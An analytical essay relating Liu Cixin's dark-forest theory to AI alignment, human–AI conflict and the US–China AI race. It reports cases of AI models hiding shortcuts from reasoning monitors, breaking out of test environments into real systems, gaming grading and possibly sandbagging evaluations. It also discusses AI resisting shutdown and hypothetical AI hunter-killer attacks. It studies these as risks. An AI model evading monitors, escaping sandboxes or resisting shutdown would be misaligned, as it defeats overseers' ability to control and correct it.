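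### How far can developers check a model's aims?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, a study of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their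 review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report.

Models' limited ability becomes less reassuring as they grow more capable. METR had already relied on it in part a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and models have improved a great deal since. Evaluators' access should at least get better. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's.

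One way to check a model's aims is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Training can easily spoil this check, as Google found by accident in a small run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon. Features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, while words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

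The run was not part of any released model, and taking a shortcut on a task is very different from plotting. But someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. The finished Gemini 4 Argon did better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

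Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After the fourth turned up, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

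But the first search had missed a case because it overlooked a set of transcripts, and a Claude reviewer could miss problems that it shares with the Claude model under review. The break-ins also reveal little about the models' aims, since the models had been told that nothing real was at stake. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

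Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. People can still read an AI's intentions much better than Liu's hunters can read each other's, but not well enough to trust a system that could defeat them.

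### Why two sides fight when a deal would be better

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks a war between people and AI systems is fairly likely if their goals conflict, the AI systems can plan around what people will do, and the two sides have roughly comparable power. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

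In the model, two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1. A war would destroy a share d of them, and the winner would take the rest. If A wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If each side has an even chance and war destroys a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any division that gave A between 40 and 60 per cent. Because war always destroys something, there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting, which is a reason to expect peace.

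A war can still break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent and people put theirs at 60. The AI will want at least 56 per cent of the resources and people at least 48, which adds up to 104 per cent. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because no such war has ever happened, and test scores don't convert into odds of victory. The two sides may also analyse evidence differently, and both have reason to bluff. People who assume that AI will always be a docile tool may see no need to bargain.

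Even if both sides know the odds exactly, a shift in power can prevent a deal. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and a war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both and destroys a fifth of them. People would win a war now 90 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, the AI will win 90 per cent of the time, and it won't accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the second period. Even if it let people have everything in the first period, peace would be worth only 1.28 to them, less than the 1.44 from fighting now.

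The AI would promise people more, because a war now is worth just 0.16 to it. But nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger, so people do better by attacking while they can. If power shifted less, the two sides could reach a deal. In this example, peace is possible as long as people's chance of winning stays at 30 per cent or higher.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. A gradual shift is less dangerous, since the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go. He compares a sudden shift with Iraq's nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

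Some bargains would also shift power themselves. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Compromise on either is hard because even a partial concession shifts some power.

Goldstein's third main cause concerns how far a war would spread. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at shared lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres might stand in human cities. In the game he uses as an illustration, a side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without familiar lines to stop at, neither side could easily be that confident.

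He also mentions lesser causes. Machines that decide very quickly may rush people into mistakes, AI systems under human rule might come to resemble an oppressed ethnic group, and leaders might start a war to divert anger about lost jobs.

To address these causes, he proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, restricting self-improvement, and making the two sides more alike. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or a part in democratic politics. These last two ideas are in tension with his argument, because land and votes are forms of power. Granting them might make a war easier to limit, but it might also hasten the shift in power that could start one.

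### Which argument assumes less?

Applied to people and AI, Goldstein's argument rests on weaker assumptions than Liu's. A power shift can cause a war even if the two sides talk constantly and understand each other's intentions perfectly. The argument requires only that one side is about to become much stronger and that nobody can hold it to its promises. Goldstein's conclusion is also weaker, since he says war is a serious risk, whereas Luo Ji says striking is a rule for everyone.

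Liu's argument assumes less in one respect, since it can bring two harmless civilizations into conflict, while Goldstein's applies only if the two sides want incompatible things. If an AI were aligned, so that it really shared people's aims, the two sides would have nothing to fight over in Goldstein's model, but in Liu's, people who couldn't verify those aims would still fear it.

But that fear need not lead to a war either. Developers don't have to build an AI system that puts its own survival first, as Ye Wenjie's civilizations do. A well-aligned system lets people shut it down even when they do so by mistake and lose something useful. The chain of suspicion needs two sides that would each rather kill than die, so it breaks if one of them accepts being switched off. However, an AI might resist shutdown even if it didn't put survival first, since being off would make almost any other goal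 hard to achieve.

Goldstein leaves out AI systems far stronger than humanity because they would have little reason to bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants. In his model, if an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 0.1 per cent of the resources, a bargain would leave people with at most about 0.2 per cent of them.

### Would rights make peace pay?

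In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose one way to make a deal more attractive. They argue that people and misaligned AI systems start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is better off disabling the other, whatever the other does. People are free to switch a system off and keep everything it has made, so it has little to lose by attacking.

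Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against cruelty to AI systems would do little to reduce the incentive to strike first. They think it would help more to give AI systems rights that companies already have, to own property, make contracts and sue. Each side could then profit from trading with the other and would lose that income by going to war. They defend these rights for the sake of human safety, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems having feelings.

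In the bargaining model, trade could greatly increase how much people can keep in a peaceful deal. If the resources total 1 and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of them, fighting is worth 0.76 to the AI, so people can keep at most 0.24. If trade increased the total to 1.5, the AI could have its 0.76 and people could keep up to 0.74.

The obvious objection is that trade would also make the AI richer and therefore more dangerous. The extra 0.5 also lasts only while people supply something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Once machines could do all the work better, people would be back to 0.24 or less.

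Economists usually reply to the second point that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others, because their own time is limited. But an AI that could copy itself would be less limited by time, and human workers also need land and energy that it might want. A better reply is that the rights could help keep the peace during the period Goldstein describes, when neither side is sure of winning, even if they don't keep it forever. People could use that time to get better at alignment. If many AI systems owned property under the same laws, they would also have a reason to oppose any AI that attacked.

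This makes the proposal reasonable for AI of roughly human power but weak protection against a superintelligence. The proposal offers the AI something now, whereas Zhang's civilization contract relies on the AI's fear of a successor. But it requires people to convince AI systems that humans won't repeal the rights as soon as it suits them.

### Would AI systems hunt one another?

Some forum writers expect a dark forest to appear among AI systems. This is speculation, as A. Nobody admits of his own version in a pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines an advanced AI that secretly studies a rival, then destroys it and all its backups, possibly in seconds. People would see only that an expensive system had mysteriously stopped working. In his scenario, the winner would eventually turn on humanity too, because people could always build another rival.

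The weakest premise is that one such "hunter-killer" would force every other AI to strike first, even if 99 per cent of them preferred to cooperate. Under Ou's rule, if one system in a hundred is hostile and the rest don't attack, attacking a randomly chosen rival makes sense only if strikes succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The peaceful systems might still attack out of fear of one another, but one hostile system wouldn't make that unavoidable.

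Backups make near-certain success hard. Suppose a rival has twenty, and the attacker has a separate 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. It will destroy all twenty only about 36 per cent of the time. The essay's answer is that the attacker would wait until it was sure, but needing to be sure is already a reason for restraint. A system far ahead of its rivals might still be able to remove them safely, as strong civilizations often did in Ou's second simulation.

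An attacker would also have to consider any witnesses it hadn't noticed. Dam points out that autonomous agents on open networks, like civilisations in space, face the decision whether to strike. On a computer network, every witness is close enough to respond quickly, and the witnesses include the people who run the data centres.

Hiding would also be difficult. Dam assumes that knowledge has to be stored somewhere, so anything capable takes up space, gives off some heat and is in principle detectable. A large AI system needs buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. It could more easily hide how capable it is by deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic's risk report treats this as a threat in its own right, and an AI would have a reason to do it if people restricted systems that scored too well.

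### Language models in dark-forest games

A few researchers have put language models into games that resemble Liu's universe. In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), models run civilizations with names such as Human, Trisolaran and Borg. Each civilization manages five resources, including technology and military strength, and may cooperate with others, stay hidden or try to annihilate them. News from more distant neighbours takes more rounds to arrive, so a model often acts on old information.

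The design includes the slow communication and uncertainty of the novels, but it can't show whether a model would come up with the dark forest argument on its own. Every civilization follows pacifism, militarism or isolationism, and the instructions for militarists already contain that argument. A second model rejects any decision that doesn't fit the civilization's current outlook, though a civilization can change its outlook.

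*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a more revealing experiment, in which nobody told the models to value survival. The models controlled agents that had to gather energy, died when it ran out, and could share, reproduce or attack. Agents shared energy when it was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the attack rate rose above 80 per cent in the strongest models tested. In another version, agents had orders to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

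Those agents mostly attacked for food, which has more to do with Ye Wenjie's second axiom than with the chain of suspicion. Fear of an opponent played a larger part in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Five language models played war games, with the same model controlling all eight countries in each game. All five escalated at times, arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' explanations cited deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

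All these models are now old, and they may have been imitating stories and strategy books rather than working out what was best for them. A more direct test would leave out the assigned outlooks and vary only how often strikes succeed. A model that followed Ou's formula would hold back while strikes often failed and begin to attack as they became more reliable, but one imitating the novel might attack in either case.

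## Does the dark forest describe the AI race between countries?

The dark forest is a poor description of the AI race between the United States and China. The two countries talk, trade and spy on each other, and nuclear weapons make a disarming first strike very unlikely to work. The resemblance is closest when one country seems about to gain a lead that nobody else could ever reverse. Some American strategists expect rivals to sabotage that country's AI projects at that point, and they want to base a system of deterrence on that threat.

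### The case that it does

Liu's argument carries over to states with a few substitutions. Security replaces survival as the first need, and states compete for chips and rare earths instead of matter. A country willing to share its research can't be sure that others will share theirs, which is a mild form of the chain of suspicion. If a country that benefits from the shared research reaches self-improving AI first, it may pull too far ahead to catch. The possibility alone may be enough to make governments guard their own work and try to hold others back.

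The dark forest explains why countries find it difficult to cooperate on AI better than it explains why one would attack another. Refusing to share a model with a rival is much less drastic than bombing its data centres.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger case by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a country that waits survives as long as its enemy fears retaliation. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

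(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike that works half the time needs a prize worth 102. One that works a tenth of the time needs a prize worth 910. The worse the war would be, the stronger the deterrent.

The paper argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, has no such restraint. A country that builds AGI and keeps control of it would dominate everyone else, and the losers could not strike back. If the leading country loses control of its AI, countries that held back suffer too.

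Suppose an AGI project has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster in which every country loses 100 points. Otherwise the winner gains 10 points and the loser gains nothing. A country that races loses 1 point for doing so, but wins. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13, while a country that lets its rival win can expect −20. Racing is the better response to a rival that is sure to race, although both countries would score zero if neither raced.

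If the rival might hold back, the expected loss from waiting is 20 multiplied by the chance that the rival races, so racing is better only when that chance is above 65 per cent. The case for preemption therefore depends on two claims, that a lead would be decisive and that the other side will probably go ahead regardless.

### The five conditions between the United States and China

The lack of an enforcer is the feature of the dark forest that best fits the AI race. No world government can make either country keep a promise about AI. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization led by China, but it has no obvious means of restraining either country.

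But states have allies. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a proof that each ally prepared to retaliate makes an attack less attractive, and that with enough allies, waiting is better whatever the other side does. Governments can also list the countries that might respond to an attack, whereas Dam's argument against striking first concerns agents that can't be sure they have found everyone nearby.

Countries can partly read each other's intentions, but the hardest question is what a government would do with power it does not yet have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. Foreign governments could worry about this even if it were deeply uncertain whether AI could provide such an advantage.

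Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could reassure other countries by giving its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and having it block any new AI without the same rule. This would resemble Liu's black domain, a self-imposed limit that others can believe in. But other countries would have to verify that the rule worked, and Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly.

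Governments can telephone each other, so slow communication is not a problem between them. The time that spies and analysts need to notice what a rival has achieved is a more relevant delay. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond.

The evidence on sudden leaps is mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Important progress can therefore go unnoticed, but R1 narrowed the gap between China and the United States instead of opening a new one.

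In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas Liu's hunters would never give away their weapons. American officials accused Moonshot of partly training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. If the officials were right, a lead in AI is hard to keep, which makes it less likely to be decisive but gives the leader another reason for secrecy.

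Of the dark forest's conditions, an advantage to striking first fits the AI race worst, at least for a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, whose bargaining model Goldstein applied to people and AI, explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test them together beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

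Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a rival with such weapons. A disarming strike is so likely to fail that, by the threshold in *Dark Forest Theory*, a country is better off waiting unless its rival is almost certain to attack.

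Leaders may not see it that way. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons may still attack. It could also target the rival's data centres, which are easier to hit than its arsenal.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overcome every other country's defences, and that no rival would trust its promise not to. Under this argument, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A country that expects sabotage has less reason to try, and the paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

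Sabotage is currently feasible because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide underground. Many labs also have poor security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a standoff as a possible default and cites precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly enough and could sabotage them.

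MAIM's name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. In this respect MAIM is like the dark forest, where a civilization strikes before a neighbour becomes too strong. It is much less like dark forest deterrence, Luo Ji's threat to reveal the positions of both Earth and Trisolaris.

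| | Dark forest deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | A Trisolaran attack on Earth | A rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Who does the damage | An unknown third party | The country that feels threatened |
| What the target loses | Its whole world | Its AI project, at least at first |
| What the side making the threat loses | Its own world too | Possibly little, unless the target retaliates |
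| Room for smaller steps | None, since nobody can take back a broadcast | A ladder from covert sabotage to strikes on data centres |
| What it depends on | Someone willing to let both worlds die | Good intelligence and projects that stay vulnerable |
| Effect of being visible | Destruction by strangers | Fewer mistaken attacks |

The last row matters most for the comparison with Liu. Under MAIM, a project that rivals can see and reach is supposed to make everyone safer, because rivals don't have to guess what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, keep data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections. Liu's civilizations could do none of this because they have to hide from one another.

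### Would the threat work?

Luo Ji's threat was so terrible to carry out that it failed once someone gentler held the switch. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI programme is easier to believe, but it deters less. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having rivals wreck it. If it has even a one in five chance of escaping sabotage, it may as well continue.

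Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if the country tried, it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. By refusing to negotiate, it would also confirm its rivals' suspicions and give them grounds for harsher measures. This answers the objection only if the rivals are willing to do more than wreck the project, which brings back the danger of war.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. The target of sabotage might also retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was too risky.

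In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. The example also supports their critics' case, because the same vague threat could protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

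Arnold objects that countries can't see each other's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but that doesn't show improvements in algorithms, which contributed to DeepSeek's advance. They might also mistake a national cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence.

Suppose a country watches 21 foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its analysts recognize a real bid 90 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10 per cent of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so fewer than a third of their alarms will be right.

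Arnold's AI Frontiers article also describes a spiral much like the chain of suspicion. If a country believes that its rival will attack once it seems close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack first. The rival knows this, so it also has a reason to attack first, and so on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these pressures, and that MAIM's red lines and inspections would reduce them. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for dangers it did not create. But if governments prepared for sabotage before agreeing on inspections, they would have more reason to hide their projects, which would make inspections harder to arrange.

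Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will cause a delay of that length through sabotage, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

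Even if the standoff began, it might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that AI projects could become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and relying on them would be dangerously unstable. Strikes would probably delay a determined country's programme rather than end it, since the country could replace the destroyed chips and move the surviving ones to its leading project.

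Several RAND researchers want to make a rival's lead in AI less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI competition requires endurance as well as speed, and that countries can gain an advantage by coping well with accidents and misuse.

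This approach follows the same logic as Ellsberg's preference for missiles that could survive a surprise attack. It conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Which approach is safer depends on whether a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. If a country could recover from falling behind, resilience would remove much of the reason to attack, but otherwise it would mainly protect whichever country was about to win.

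### Are the novels a guide to Chinese strategy?

Some scholars treat Liu's fiction as evidence of how China will behave. *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* (Callahan, 2023) argues that official sources reveal less than they used to because Xi Jinping's government has severely restricted independent thought. Callahan thinks science fiction is now the best guide to China's global strategy.

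Callahan reads the trilogy as a parable of China's relations with the United States. The Trisolarans hold back Earth's science, and in his account China sees itself as the underdog in a scientific struggle for survival. In the trilogy's cosmic sociology, every relationship is a contest that only one side can win, and Callahan thinks Chinese policy under Xi is coming to reflect this outlook.

His own account gives a reason for doubt. He notes that Liu's novels promoted rivalry during the decades when China was opening its economy to the world. Anyone who used the novels to predict Chinese policy then would have been wrong, so a closer match now could be a coincidence.

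Liu's other fiction also has a different message. In *The Wandering Earth*, all of humanity escapes on one moving planet. Callahan compares this with a speech in which Xi described countries as passengers on the same ship. A reader who already knows what China has done can pick whichever story fits. Liu has also said that the dark forest does not apply between humans.

Chenchen Zhang has better evidence that an official body found the trilogy useful. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu discussed why the novel's humans chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. The Communist Youth League's official account compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States in an answer that received more than 80,000 votes. The general message of the popular answers was that a nation should keep building its military strength and never take peace for granted.

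This shows how the League wanted readers to see the United States, but not how Chinese officials make decisions about AI. Zhang also warns against treating the novels as a uniquely Chinese view of the world. Cosmic sociology closely resembles neorealism, which began in the United States, as did MAIM.

Chinese companies' handling of their models is more direct evidence. Callahan says that Liu's fiction treats knowledge as something to control, yet Moonshot and others have given away the weights of some of their best models. There are signs that Beijing may restrict such releases, and if it does, those rules will be better evidence of its strategy than the novels are.

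### Can talk of a race start one?

In the earlier example, racing was the better choice only if the rival was more than 65 per cent likely to race. If both governments put the chance at 40 per cent, both hold back. If speeches and headlines then persuade them that it is 70 per cent, both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Talk can't have this effect on a country that would race whatever its rival did.

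The best-known historical parallel is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, and the United States expanded its programme to catch up. In the early 1960s it became clear that the United States had been ahead. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in the Harvard International Review, argues that a supposed "AI gap" with China could similarly lead companies and governments to neglect safety.

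The missile gap shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can contribute to a buildup. It is weaker evidence about the effect of calling a competition a race, because the Americans were wrong about the number of Soviet missiles and might have built many of their own without the scare. A better test would be to give two groups of officials the same facts about a rival's progress, describe the competition as a race to only one group, and compare how many in each choose to skip safety tests.

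Talk of a race has at least served as an argument against regulation. According to the Harvard International Review essay, Schmidt and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China. Schmidt later helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats an unrestrained race as a danger.

Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but governments that fear sabotage or theft have good reason to keep their progress secret.

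## Does the imagery encourage or crowd out concern about alignment?

The novels probably have little effect on concern about alignment in either direction, though the evidence is indirect. Several Chinese writers warn about losing control of AI without mentioning Liu, including one who wrote an official warning in November 2026. A few others build on his ideas. Surveys and experiments provide only weak evidence, because the most relevant ones are about AI in general or about other stories and metaphors.

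### Three hypotheses

The imagery might encourage concern by helping people picture risks that otherwise sound far-fetched. Alignment researchers ask the public to take seriously the possibility of a mind that is far more capable than a human's, has aims nobody can read and could do irreversible harm. Readers of the trilogy have encountered such minds in fiction and seen humans badly underestimate them.

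The imagery might instead crowd out concern about alignment by giving people the wrong idea of what to do. Liu's humans can hide from the Trisolarans, threaten them or fight them, but they cannot influence what the Trisolarans want. Developers do influence what an AI wants, and much of alignment consists of using that influence well. The threat in the novels also comes from outside, so readers who think of AI risk the same way may look for it in a rival country's laboratory and overlook the system their own company is training.

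The third novel also makes faster technology look like the remedy. Cheng Xin stops the research on light-speed ships, so almost nobody escapes when the Solar System collapses. A reader who applied this to AI could conclude that restraint is fatal, but the ships would have saved people from an existing danger, whereas faster AI development could create the danger. The black domain, which makes its inhabitants safe by limiting them, would be a better model for alignment, but the humans in the novel don't choose it.

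The imagery may also be just decoration, as it seems to be in most company names and business slogans. A writer could then delete the reference to Liu without changing the argument.

| Hypothesis | What one would expect of readers | What one would expect of writers on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouragement | They worry more about AI than similar people who haven't read the novels, and give more support to alignment work | They use the novels to explain how people could lose control |
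| Crowding out | They may worry just as much, but prefer speed, secrecy or defence to work on an AI's aims | They use the novels to argue for racing or striking first |
| Decoration | They think much the same as similar people who haven't read the novels | They use the novels for names, titles and quotations |

A reader could fit both the first two rows by becoming more worried about AI and less interested in alignment. A survey that measured only worry would miss this. Comparing readers with everyone else could also mislead, because people who choose to read three long science fiction novels probably already had unusual views about technology.

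### An official warning without aliens

The strongest test among official texts is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) says in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

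The essay does not mention Liu, aliens or science fiction. Its main image for AI is a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day and that people must learn to ride well. Its vocabulary also differs from Liu's. Liu's term for a technological explosion uses the word 爆炸, as does a common Chinese term for an intelligence explosion. Qing Yuan instead writes 智能爆发, which jacquesthibs notes some Chinese readers understand more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

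Qing Yuan's reasoning also differs from that of the dark forest because it treats an AI's aims as something people can influence. In this account, an AI's dangerous goals develop as the technology does, and people should use values common to all humanity to shape the values of AI. For relations between countries, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust one project at a time. Liu's civilizations can't build trust this way, because the first contact may get them killed.

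The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Someone who had absorbed Liu's outlook could have written that sentence without quoting him, and a formal essay in a Party journal is unlikely to mention novels anyway. So the lack of any reference to Liu is only modest evidence that his novels had no influence.

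The journal's website has used fiction, though. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compares the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong also reports that Americans saw the incident as a preview of *The Terminator*, and explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

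Zhong's choices suit the incident better than the dark forest would. The models weren't afraid of Hugging Face or forced to guess its intentions. They pursued a narrow goal further than their developers wanted, which is an alignment problem. *The Terminator*, which depicts a war between humans and machines, fits less well than the paperclips, which Zhong uses to explain that an AI can do great harm without malice.

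The timing also suggests that something other than the novels prompted the November warning. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September, after several American AI leaders called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, he put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction, which *Qiushi* raised two months later.

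The trilogy had been popular for over a decade by then, so it can't easily explain a change between September and November. New incidents and talks with the United States are likelier causes. It may also be that nothing changed and the two authors just had different priorities. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in mid-September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. And jacquesthibs points out that some people may read the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own view rather than a new policy, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown.

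### What other Chinese writers compare AI to

Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese researcher on AI ethics, explains alignment to a general audience without comparing AI to aliens. In an interview with 人民日报 (2026), the Chinese edition of People's Daily, he says the real long-term challenge is to align superintelligence with human expectations. Developers currently train models towards the answers that human judges prefer, and Zeng thinks this will probably fail with a superintelligence. He hopes that such an AI could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, which he considers safer than relying only on rules that people instil. He would also rather slow development a little than risk disaster by rushing.

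In foreign policy, the usual comparison for AI is nuclear weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), observe that scholars and policymakers use it to understand AI's risks and to design institutions for controlling them. They object that it hides differences between the technologies, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. Still, the nuclear comparison offers governments a history of treaties and inspections to copy, and the dark forest does not.

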